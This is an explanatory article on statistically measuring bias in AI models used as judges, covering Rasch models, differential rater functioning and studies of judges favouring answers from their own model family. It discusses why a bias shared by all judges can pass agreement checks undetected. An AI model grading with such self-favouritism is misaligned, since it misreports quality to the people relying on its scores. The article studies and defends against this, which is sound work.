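None of the seven judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met both standards on every criterion. Larger models were generally more consistent on text. For example, GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.06 for the fluency of summaries, while GPT-4o-mini had 0.60. On images, the ratios ran from 0.16 to 1.32, although reliability stayed between 0.80 and 0.96. Apparently, the judges could rank images fairly precisely with any one prompt, but the meaning of a given score changed with the prompt's wording. In further tests on dialogue,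 more detailed instructions tended to improve consistency, and a five-point scale gave higher reliability than a three-point one.

A judge can meet both standards and still favour its own family. If it adds a point to its family's answers under every wording, the measurement model will rate those answers as better, because it estimates quality only from that judge's scores. Adding authors as groups would help only a little. The DIF test could detect a wording under which the judge scores a family differently than it does under the other three, but a bias common to all four wordings would remain hidden in the quality estimates.

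Choi and colleagues compare each judge with human raters in a second stage, but they look at the spread and overall distribution of the quality estimates, which wouldn't show which authors gain. They acknowledge that their model does not capture self-preference, position bias or a preference for long answers, and leave these to future work with DIF.

### Judges as a separate facet

Judges often score an answer on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. With judges as items, every combination of judge and criterion needs its own severity, so eight judges and five criteria need 40. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989 for human raters, instead gives each judge one severity and each criterion one difficulty, 13 parameters in all. For answer n, criterion i, judge j and score k, the model is

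ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds of giving score k instead of the next score down. The terms on the right are

- θ_n, the latent quality of the answer;
- δ_i, the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if even good answers rarely score well on it;
- α_j, the severity of the judge;
- τ_k, the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose an answer has quality 1.0, the criterion has difficulty 0.2 and the judge has severity 0.5. Subtracting the difficulty and severity from the quality leaves 0.3. On a scale from 1 to 3 with thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7, subtracting each threshold from 0.3 gives log odds of 1.0 for a 2 over a 1, and −0.4 for a 3 over a 2. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have relative weights of 1, e^1.0 = 2.72 and e^(1.0 − 0.4) = 1.82. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 18%, 49% and 33%, and an average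 score of 2.15.

In the graded response model, each threshold separates all the scores above it from all the scores below. Here a threshold applies to only two neighbouring scores, so the thresholds need not rise in order. If they are out of order, the judges may not be using the scale as its designers intended.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much severity can matter in essay grading. The audit had 12 models from four providers score student essays, including 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Eleven models scored every essay at least three times. The twelfth, an older Claude model, scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider restricted access partway through. The audit made 110,571 calls to the models, including those for side experiments. Sunkavalli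 fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The human score's severity was set to zero as a reference point.

On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' severities spanned 219 points, or 2.72 logits. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained humans differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the AI judges differed by 15% to 33%.

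A new version of a model can grade more harshly or more leniently than the previous one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the ENEM scores by 133 points, and all five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain. An analyst who pools grades from two versions under one α_j may therefore be averaging two different severities.

Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the ENEM scores among its sources. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57% and judge severity for 17%. After allowing for severity, judges' disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14%. If language models had written the essays, favouritism that differed between judges would have contributed to that 14%. Calibrating each judge on 100 human-scored essays reduced its typical error from 191 to 160 points but could not remove the disagreements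 about individual essays.

Students wrote the graded work, so the audit does not test whether AI graders favour work written by models. It also cannot compare groups of students, because the datasets contain no demographic information.

Each judge gave all five of an essay's ENEM competency scores in a single call, and these scores were more alike than the model's assumption of local independence allows. Sunkavalli therefore treated the fitted model as a description and checked its severity estimates against plain averages, which ranked the judges in the same order.

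Another limit of the standard model is its assumption that all raters are equally consistent and all criteria equally discriminating, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. They extend the model to give each rater and each criterion its own discrimination, and apply it to human raters.

Under the standard model, a fair judge with lower discrimination than the rest of the panel would appear biased against strong authors and in favour of weak ones. Sunkavalli found a related pattern in two of the four sets of English essays, where all 11 judges were harsher on the better essays, relative to a human rater. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

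### Adding the author

Favouritism depends on both the judge and the author, so the model needs a term that depends on both. Let g be the author of answer n, and let φ_jg be the extra credit that judge j gives that author:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + φ_jg

If φ is 0.5 in the earlier example, the chance of scoring 1 falls from 18% to 10%, the chance of scoring 2 falls from 49% to 43%, and the chance of scoring 3 rises from 33% to 47%. The average score rises from 2.15 to 2.38, although the answer is no better.

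Researchers who study human raters call this kind of difference differential rater functioning. It is the same thing as DIF, with the judge in the place of the item. To see why, take a single criterion with a pass/fail grade, so that δ and τ are constants that can merge into the severity. If the judge gives other authors no extra credit, its two equations are

other authors: logit P = θ − α

own family: logit P = θ − (α − φ)

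The judge behaves like an exam question that is easier for one group by φ logits. Two answers of equal quality from different groups have different chances of passing, which is DIF by definition. The DIF is uniform because a judge's discrimination is the same for all authors in the Rasch model.

One common way to estimate the difference is to fit the model with φ included and test whether φ is zero. Another is to estimate the judge's severity separately for each group of answers and compare the results. If a judge's severity is 0.8 for other authors' answers and 0.3 for its own family's, with a standard error of 0.12 each, the difference is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.17, or about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

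Both methods need quality estimates that put the two groups of answers on a common scale. If every judge gives an author the same extra credit, the grades alone cannot show whether that advantage belongs in φ or θ.

Some models already contain a more detailed version of this term. Mignemi and colleagues include a separate bias for every combination of rater and person rated. They assume that each rater's biases average zero, and they measure the rater's inconsistency by the spread of these biases. A positive bias means extra severity, so a judge that favours one author would have biases that average below zero for that author's answers. Unless the model accounts for who wrote each answer, this pattern will be counted as ordinary inconsistency.

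### Bias that depends on something other than the author

A judge's severity can also vary with the criterion, the subject matter or the language, and most published work of this kind examines such differences. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared how nine AI models and people rate hate speech. They used an existing collection of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from the comment's general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. They used these human ratings to fix the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question, then estimated the models' severities and thresholds on that human scale.

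A high score here means a more hateful comment, so a model with low severity flags comments more readily. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater. The last column of the table converts each model's severity into an odds ratio relative to a rater with zero severity.

| Model | Severity (logits) | Relative odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings |
|---|---|---|
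| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.56 |

These severities depend partly on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked the ten questions in reverse order, four models became significantly more severe. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most, and its odds of choosing a more hateful rating fell by a factor of 1.84. Asking each question in a separate call moved MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03, though most of the other models moved by less than 0.2.

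Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of model and question. Of these 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero at the 10% level or stricter, while chance alone would produce about nine. All nine models labeled comments as hate speech more readily than their general severity predicted. They were generally more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

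Another set of terms let each model's severity vary with the group a comment targeted. The models rated 5,990 comments about 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general severity predicted, while the models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models tended to flag comments about Black people less readily than predicted, and the less capable ones more readily.

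The result about Muslims depends on the human anchor. If the nine models had set the scale themselves, the part of the shift they all shared would have made the comments about Muslims look more hateful, and the bias would have been hard to see. Sachdeva and Boudol also fit a scale to the models' ratings alone. It ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on it.

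Their thresholds were also out of order, even though the models agreed with one another fairly well. On the violence question, for instance, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The anchor makes human ratings the standard, but people can be biased too. Earlier research found that annotators rate comments differently when they target a group the annotators identify with. The odds ratios for comments about Muslims show that the models and the human raters differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

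This study tests whether AI graders are sensitive to whom a comment is about. It does not test whether they favour particular authors, since people wrote all the comments and the analysis did not group them by writer. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend the same methods for judges of AI-written answers but do not try them for that purpose.

The essay audit includes an exploratory test of whether severity carries over from one collection to another. Between the Portuguese and English essays, the judges' severities shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the test flagged 5 of 11 judges. Much of this may be due to the rubric, because severities shifted over a similar range (−0.79 to +0.41) when the judges gave the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five competency scores. A severity estimate from one task is therefore a poor basis for correcting grades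 in another.

*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, 2026) proposes a check for bias against groups of human authors. It would look for judges that give too little credit to answers that are written in African American Vernacular English, are written in the author's second language, or reach a valid conclusion in an unusual way. The judge would score each answer without access to the author's group, which a separate program would add afterwards. The check would then match answers by human ratings of competence and use the standardization method to sort any disadvantage into classes A, B and C.

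The proposal adds a second test with pairs of answers that show the same competence in different styles. Under its rules, nobody could approve a judge based on synthetic data or without human labels. Assuncao presents the design without results, so its accuracy is unknown. The design also depends on human ratings that are fair to the dialects and styles in question.

### What remains when the model omits the author

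Suppose eight judges each grade equal numbers of answers from eight families, including their own. One judge gives its own family 0.8 logits of extra credit, and the others favour no family. An analyst who fits the model without φ will attribute about 0.1 logits of this to the quality of the family's answers, because one judge in eight raised their grades. The judge will also appear about 0.1 logits more lenient than it is, because it inflated one eighth of its grades. The remaining 0.6 or so will appear in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and those the model predicts.

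Residuals can therefore contain evidence of favouritism, but the analyst has to keep track of their direction. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) instead use residuals to examine whether people and AI models have trouble with the same cases. They had 17 open-weight models score 1,600 news summaries, which eight people had already rated, on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source article. They then fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings.

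Residual hardness is the average size of the residuals for one summary on one criterion. If the model predicts a 4 from each of three judges and they give 5, 4 and 2, the residual hardness is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

Human and AI estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of hardness correlated at only 0.15. A summary counted as "hard" for a group if its hardness was above that group's overall median. The largest mismatch was in consistency with the source, where 75% of the summaries were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. Coherence showed the opposite pattern, with 35% hard for the models and 57% hard for people.

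Weak judges do not explain the mismatch. When Cong and colleagues kept only the expert human raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.09.

This analysis measures shared difficulty and has no author term. Hardness also doesn't depend on the sign of each residual, so a score one point too high counts the same as a score one point too low. Averaging one judge's signed residuals over all of one author's answers would come closer to measuring φ, but would still underestimate it somewhat, as the 0.8-logit example shows.

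### Studies that include the author

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine a many-facet Rasch model for scores with a pairwise model that has an author term:

logit P(judge r prefers A to B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_Ar − λ_Br

Here θ is each competing model's ability, γ is position bias, and λ_Ar is the judge's affinity for author A. Katoch and colleagues fitted the combined model to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, adjusting also for answer length. They estimated GPT-4's affinity for models from its own family at 0.411 logits. At that value, GPT-4 would pick a model from its own family over an equally able model from another family about 60% of the time.

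This tests for favouritism based on authorship, but Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for the estimate. A more basic problem is that one judge's pairwise verdicts would fit equally well if the family's models had 0.411 logits more ability and the judge had no affinity for them. The fitting method penalizes large parameter values, which can produce a single answer without new evidence about quality.

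It is also puzzling that the full set of corrections raised the provider-affiliated models the most, since removing favouritism should lower the favoured models.

Chae and colleagues used ten models as both authors and judges. To avoid differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story constraints from a shared list of 200 rather than write anything, and repeated this 30 times. The ten judges then scored all 300 selections three times each, without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so its raw gap could reflect quality.

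To separate the two, Chae and colleagues fitted a model with the same facets as the Rasch model, but for raw scores instead of log odds. It has terms for the judge's severity, the author's quality and the individual selection, plus a self term for judges scoring their own work. With all ten judges, the self term was +0.181 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections. Without them, the self term fell to +0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06).

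Low discrimination could explain why two judges had such a large effect. A judge that gives everyone nearly the same score will not mark down its own poor selections as much as the rest of the panel does. The model predicts that it will, and counts the difference as self-preference.

Individual judges can show favouritism even when the average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and allowed the self term to differ between them, they found no significant average effect. But the term varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the measure, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark theirs down. Each judge's effect is relative to the panel, because the model's estimate of an author's quality comes from the same ten judges.

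## Why scores alone cannot reveal a bias that every judge shares

When every judge on a panel favours the same author to the same degree, the grades look the same as they would if the judges were fair and the author were better. The story-selection study could therefore measure self-preference only relative to the panel, and a larger sample would not have changed this.

### The argument step by step

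The argument has four premises.

1. A judge's grade depends on the answer's latent quality and the judge's favouritism, as well as on severity and chance.
2. Nobody observes quality, so an analyst has to infer it from the grades.
3. An author's average quality can take any value. A DIF analysis has to allow this, because treating all authors as equally good would rule out impact in advance.
4. Nobody knows beforehand that any particular judge is fair.

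Suppose answer n comes from author g. Let θ_n be its quality, a_j the discrimination of judge j, d_j the judge's intercept (its general leniency), and φ_jg its favouritism towards the author. The model for a pass/fail grade is then

logit P(judge j passes answer n) = a_j θ_n + d_j + φ_jg

A judge that gives every author the same extra credit is lenient, so favouritism has to be measured against a baseline. The analyst picks one author as the reference and sets every judge's favouritism towards that author to zero.

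Now take any number c and any author other than the reference. Add c to the quality of all this author's answers, and subtract a_j × c from each judge's favouritism towards the author. The logit becomes

a_j (θ_n + c) + d_j + (φ_jg − a_j c) = a_j θ_n + d_j + φ_jg

The two terms containing c cancel for every judge and every answer, so each predicted pass rate stays the same. The probability of any combination of grades also stays the same, because under local independence it is the product of the individual probabilities. The model therefore fits the grades equally well for every value of c, so an analyst cannot determine c from the grades alone.

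Wallin and Huang derive the same shift for exam questions. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, 2023) calls DIF detection "ill-posed" when no question is known to be fair and the analyst makes no further assumptions.

Testing specialists have known about this problem for decades. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) quotes a 1981 chapter by J. D. Scheuneman, who explained that the average bias of a test's questions becomes part of the apparent difference between the groups. An analyst can then detect only how bias varies from question to question. The undetected average can greatly affect the results. In an invented example from the paper, primary and secondary school pupils take the same three arithmetic questions. Two analyses fit the answers equally well but make different assumptions about which questions are equally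 hard for both groups. Half of the secondary pupils reach the pass mark in one analysis, compared with about 10% in the other.

### Three judges and three explanations

Suppose three equally strict judges, each with a discrimination of 1, grade texts by people and by an AI model. Within each source, all texts are equally good. Each judge passes 50% of the human texts and 62% of the AI texts.

| | Shared favouritism | Better AI text | Worse AI text, strong favouritism |
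|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of human text (logits) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of AI text (logits) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each judge's favouritism towards AI text (logits) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Human texts that each judge passes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AI texts that each judge passes | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| AI texts that all three judges pass | 24% | 24% | 24% |

An editor who replaced human writers with the model would gain nothing in the first case, get better text in the second and get worse text in the third. The judges agree equally often in all three, so their agreement doesn't show which case the editor is in. A DIF test would also give the same result each time, because the analyst would run it on the same grades.

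When judges differ in discrimination, a shared bias is perfectly hidden if it is proportional to each judge's discrimination. For example, if the judges' discriminations are 0.5, 1 and 2, and AI text really is better by 0.5, fair judges will give it advantages of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 logits. If the texts are equally good, judges biased towards AI text by exactly these amounts would produce the same grades. The bias would follow this pattern if every judge mistook some feature of the AI text for quality.

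Suppose instead that all three judges show an advantage of 0.5. No single difference in quality can explain this, because it would have to be 1.0 for the first judge, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. An analyst who knows the discriminations can conclude that at least one judge is biased, but can't tell from the grades which ones are. If the texts are equally good, all three judges favour AI text by 0.5. If AI text is better by 0.5, the first judge favours it by 0.25, the second is fair, and the third is biased against it by 0.5.

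### What one, two and many judges determine

When discriminations are equal, the advantage each judge gives AI text is the quality gap plus that judge's favouritism. Each judge contributes one measurement and one unknown, its favouritism. The quality gap is also unknown and is the same for every judge, so there is always one more unknown than there are measurements.

| Judges | Measured advantages | Unknowns | What the grades determine about favouritism |
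|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | The difference between the two judges |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | Every difference between judges, but not the level they share |

Suppose two judges show advantages for AI text of 0.9 and 0.4 logits. Subtracting one from the other removes the quality gap, so the first judge must favour AI text by 0.5 logits more than the second does. The first judge might favour AI text by 0.5 while the second is fair, the first might be fair while the second is biased against AI text by 0.5, or both might favour it, by 0.9 and 0.4.

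Grades from eight judges can show in detail which judges favour AI text more than others, but not how much favouritism they all share. Adding 0.3 to every judge's favouritism and subtracting 0.3 from the quality of AI text would leave every grade unchanged. If the judges' discriminations are known but unequal, the analyst has to divide the advantage each judge gives AI text by that judge's discrimination before comparing judges, so that all the advantages are in units of quality.

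### Comparing judges in pairs

The shift leaves the differences between judges unchanged. Bechger and Maris (2015) base a DIF test on this fact in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*. They argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a single question shows DIF, because people's answers determine only how much harder one question is than another, not how difficult any single question is. They therefore look for pairs of questions whose relative difficulty changes from one group to the other.

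To see how this works for judges, consider the answers on which two judges disagree. Under the Rasch model, with severities α₁ and α₂, an answer of quality θ has these odds of passing only the first judge rather than only the second:

P(only judge 1 passes it) / P(only judge 2 passes it) = e^(θ − α₁) / e^(θ − α₂) = e^(α₂ − α₁)

Answer quality cancels out, so the odds are the same for good and bad answers. The analyst can count the two kinds of disagreement and take the logarithm of their ratio. Bechger and Maris borrow this estimate from earlier work on the Rasch model. Suppose the counts are as follows.

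| Source of the text | Only judge 1 passes it | Only judge 2 passes it | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 20 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Human | 45 | 30 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |

Judge 1 is more lenient on both kinds of text, but the gap between the judges is 0.69 logits wider on AI text. The standard error of this difference is √(1/60 + 1/20 + 1/45 + 1/30) = 0.35. The difference is just under two standard errors, barely significant at the 5% level. This result holds whether AI text is better than human text, worse or equally good.

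A larger panel gives one such contrast for every pair of judges. In an example by Bechger and Maris, three questions have difficulties of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in one group and 1.0, 0 and 0.5 in the other. If these were the severities of three judges towards human and AI text, the second and third judges would be 0.5 apart on both kinds of text, while the first judge's severity relative to each of them would rise by 1.5 from human to AI text. Bechger and Maris simulated 200 people in each group. Their overall test for DIF gave a chi-square of 20.5, above the 5% threshold of 5.99, and the pairwise tests flagged the two pairs that included the first question. The contrasts would be the same whether the first judge was 1.5 logits harsher on AI text than on human text or the other two were 1.5 logits more lenient on it.

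Smaller changes require more data. In another simulation, with 30 questions, Bechger and Maris found that detecting even moderate changes in a pair required at least 500 people per group.

Pairwise contrasts can also explain why tests of single questions sometimes give unstable results. Bechger and Maris applied three standard DIF tests to six questions answered by 2,768 Dutch student teachers, comparing students from vocational education with those who came straight from secondary school. All three tests flagged the same four questions. When they removed two of these and ran the tests again, the other two no longer showed DIF, but a previously unflagged question did. The contrasts suggested that the questions formed three clusters, of one, two and three questions, with stable relative difficulties inside each cluster. Removing the cluster of two left one question against three, and the tests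 then flagged the single question. An analyst who drops suspicious judges from a panel and repeats the test could see the same reversal.

If all the judges share one bias, they form a single cluster and every contrast is zero, as it would be if they were all fair. Wallin and Huang point out that a zero contrast does not prove that either item is fair, and that a non-zero contrast shows that the two items do not treat the groups alike without showing which one is responsible.

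### Would more answers help?

As in the 80/60 example, extra answers only measure the sum of quality and favouritism more precisely. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show this with a popular correction for judges that prefer long or well-formatted answers. The correction starts from the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparison, in which the log odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their quality. It then adds a term for a feature x, such as length:

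logit P(judge prefers A to B) = (θ_A + βx_A) − (θ_B + βx_B)

The coefficient β is meant to capture the judge's preference for length, so that θ measures only quality. But adding any number k to β and subtracting k times x from each answer's θ leaves every prediction unchanged. This is the same shift as before, with length in place of authorship.

Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of real judges by fixing β at different values and fitting the rest of the model to the data each time. The fit was equally good at every value, to four decimal places, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. This means the comparisons contained no information about β, because otherwise the model would have fit best near one value.

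Analysts who use this correction still get a single "debiased" score because their software adds a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are likely before any data are analyzed. Here the assumption is that quality and length are uncorrelated. If better answers also tend to be longer, the correction removes some real quality along with the bias. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helps only when the true correlation is below a limit, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across set-ups. It improved results on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, but made them worse on two other datasets, SummEval and Nectar.

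When the assumption is roughly right, the correction can help a lot. It led five cheap judges that were biased but otherwise competent to rank more of the best answers at the top, an increase of 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for frontier models used as judges.

### Would more judges help?

Each new judge adds one measurement but also one unknown, its own favouritism, so there is still one more unknown than there are measurements. Adding a fair judge might even mislead an analyst. Suppose the three judges in the earlier example all favour AI text by 0.5 logits, the texts are equally good, and a fourth judge with no favouritism joins. The measured advantages for AI text are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 logits. The analyst might conclude that AI text is better by 0.5 logits and that the fourth judge is biased against it.

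Some analysts set the panel's average favouritism to zero so that the model has a single solution. In this example, the three biased judges would then each appear to favour AI text by only 0.125, and the fair judge would appear biased against it by 0.375.

Adding a new judge helps if the analyst has an independent reason to trust it. But that trust is what provides the missing number, and one trusted judge could have provided it without the other three. Likewise, adding human graders to the panel leaves the shift in place unless the analyst assumes that they treat the authors fairly.

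### Would a richer model help?

Adding parameters usually gives the model more ways to fit the same grades. The derivation above already allowed every judge its own severity and discrimination. Wallin and Huang show that if a judge's discrimination can also differ between authors, each author's scale can stretch as well as shift. An analyst could double the spread of an author's quality and halve every judge's discrimination for that author without changing any prediction. The grades then leave two numbers undetermined for each author, the shift and the stretch, instead of one.

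The pairwise contrasts also become harder to use, because the distance between two judges now depends on an arbitrary unit. For this case, Bechger and Maris propose measuring that distance relative to the distance between a reference pair of judges. Learning anything about relative severity then requires at least three judges.

A shared bias can also be more complicated than a constant bonus. Suppose every judge overrates an author's weak answers and grades its strong ones correctly. Fair judges would give the same grades to an author whose weak answers really were better. An analyst could detect such a bias by assuming that the author's quality follows a certain distribution, such as a bell curve, but the result would be only as reliable as that assumption.

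Recording each judge's confidence instead of only its verdict doesn't solve the problem either. The recorded probability gives the logit more precisely, but the logit is still a sum of quality and favouritism. To separate them, the analyst needs something that determines one of the two, such as a judge known to be fair, a limit on how many judges are biased, or outside evidence about quality.

### Shared errors in real panels

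Two studies from 2026 suggest that real judges make related mistakes, so a perfectly shared bias is more than a theoretical concern. The model that Ba and colleagues fit to panels of judges estimates only the preference the judges share. Across their five benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong for 19% to 37% of the items.

Some of these errors leave traces even when the judges agree. Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on which every judge had voted the same way, so the votes could not separate them. In a pair of one wrong and one right verdict, the wrong one had the higher risk score 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, all the judges chose an answer from Chatbot Arena that people had rejected in favor of another, but the panel's preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the two answers.

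The score compares each judge with a prediction based on the other judges. This is useful for catching unstable verdicts, but favouritism towards an author is likely to be more stable. If the whole panel confidently favours one author, the model will treat the favouritism as part of the shared preference. Each judge will then match the prediction, so the risk will look low.

The other study, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), gives an example of a shared tendency. It compared how language models describe themselves with how they behave. The models wrote 2,500 responses to everyday prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses on five traits, and none rated a model from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses.

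One of the traits was verbosity, which Contreras defines as unrequested extras such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so a long response is not necessarily verbose. Yet the judges' average verbosity rating for each model had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. The judges passed the usual agreement check, with an average correlation of 0.66 on this trait against a minimum of 0.65 that Contreras had set in advance. Contreras notes that combining several judges, checking their agreement and reversing the order of answers address differences among judges but do not remove a bias they share.

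Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.44 is probably noise. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about √0.31 = 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by this limit gives 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the human correlation is also wide, from 0.08 to 0.73. The judges clearly rely heavily on length, but the evidence that people rely on it much less is weaker.

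Contreras found a second divergence on responsiveness, a trait that covers adapting to users and engaging with them. Models that described themselves as responsive tended to get higher ratings from the judges (a correlation of 0.53), but not clearly from people (0.18). Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link with the judges. The difference between the two correlations was significant at the 5% level, but Contreras considers it only suggestive because it comes from a single test with no correction for the number of traits. If the difference is real, the judges and the models they rate share some standard for a good assistant that people apply less strongly, and comparing the three judges with one another could not have revealed it.

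## Assumptions that can stand in for a judge known to be fair

An analyst cannot tell from the grades alone how much of the advantage that all the judges give an author is quality and how much is favouritism. This leaves one unknown number for each author, which the analyst can settle only with an assumption. Psychometricians have proposed several such assumptions, and the same grades can lead to quite different conclusions depending on which one the analyst chooses.

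To compare these assumptions, suppose five judges with equal discrimination grade the answers of one author and of a reference author. The author's answers are truly 0.3 logits better. Three judges are fair in panel A, but only two in panel B. The favouritism values for panel A come from an example by Wallin and Huang.

| Judge | Favouritism, panel A | Measured advantage, panel A | Favouritism, panel B | Measured advantage, panel B |
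|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The analyst sees only the measured advantages, each of which is the quality gap of 0.3 plus the judge's favouritism.

### Naming a fair judge

The simplest assumption is that a particular judge, called the anchor, is fair. The analyst sets the anchor's favouritism to zero and uses its measured advantage as the estimate of the quality gap. The analyst then subtracts that gap from the other judges' measured advantages to estimate their favouritism. With judge 1 as the anchor, the estimates are correct for both panels.

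With judge 5 as the anchor, the quality gap appears to be 1.1. The favouritism values in panel A become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three fair judges look hostile and the most biased one looks fair. These estimates fit the grades exactly as well as the true values. Using two anchors is a partial check, because no single quality gap could make both judge 1 and judge 5 fair, but the check would miss a bias that both anchors shared equally, since they would agree perfectly.

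Exam designers have trouble choosing anchors too. In an example from *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), a test for DIF anywhere in an exam gave a statistic of 249.4, far above the 5% threshold of 21.0, so there was clearly DIF somewhere. But the questions that appeared responsible depended heavily on the anchor, and no way of choosing the anchor was obviously right.

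For AI judges, a natural stand-in, or anchor, is a model from a developer with no stake in the comparison, or a set of human scores. Either could share the judges' biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that two judges and two anchors are enough to estimate how far each anchor shares the judges' common error, provided there is only one. A bias that affects every judge and anchor equally would still be measured as quality. Both of the real panels that Sunkavalli tried, one of human raters and one of models from six providers, failed the method's preliminary check of its assumptions.

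### Assuming that biases cancel out

An analyst who can't name a fair judge might assume that the panel is fair on average, meaning that its judges' biases sum to zero. The estimate of the quality gap is then the average measured advantage, which is 0.58 in panel A and 0.72 in panel B. Both estimates are too high because all the bias in these panels favours the author. The assumption suits judges whose tastes differ in unrelated ways, with some helping an author and others hurting it, but family preference only helps.

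An average is also sensitive to extreme judges. If judge 5's favouritism rose from 0.8 to 2.8, the estimated quality gap would rise by 0.4. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that when a panel averages its scores, a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit.

With small-variance priors, the analyst assumes that each judge's favouritism comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small standard deviation, so no judge has to be exactly fair. A normal distribution penalizes the squares of the deviations, and the average minimizes the sum of those squares. With no other information about quality, the best estimate for panel A is therefore the average, which is again 0.58.

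The chosen standard deviation determines how certain the result appears. Even with unlimited answers, a value of 0.1 gives a 95% interval for the quality gap of 0.49 to 0.67, which excludes the true gap of 0.3. A value of 0.5 gives 0.14 to 1.02, which includes the true gap but is too wide to be very informative. Wallin and Huang recommend checking how much the conclusions change with the standard deviation.

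### Removing suspicious judges

ETS drops suspicious questions from the matching score and runs the analysis again, which is generally called purification. An analyst could similarly start with all five judges as anchors, repeatedly remove the one furthest from the anchors' average, and stop when all the remaining anchors are within 0.3 of their average.

In panel A, the average is 0.58 and judge 5 is furthest from it, at 1.1. Without judge 5, the average is 0.45 and judge 4 is furthest from it, at 0.9. Without judge 4 as well, the remaining three judges each show an advantage of 0.3, which is the correct quality gap.

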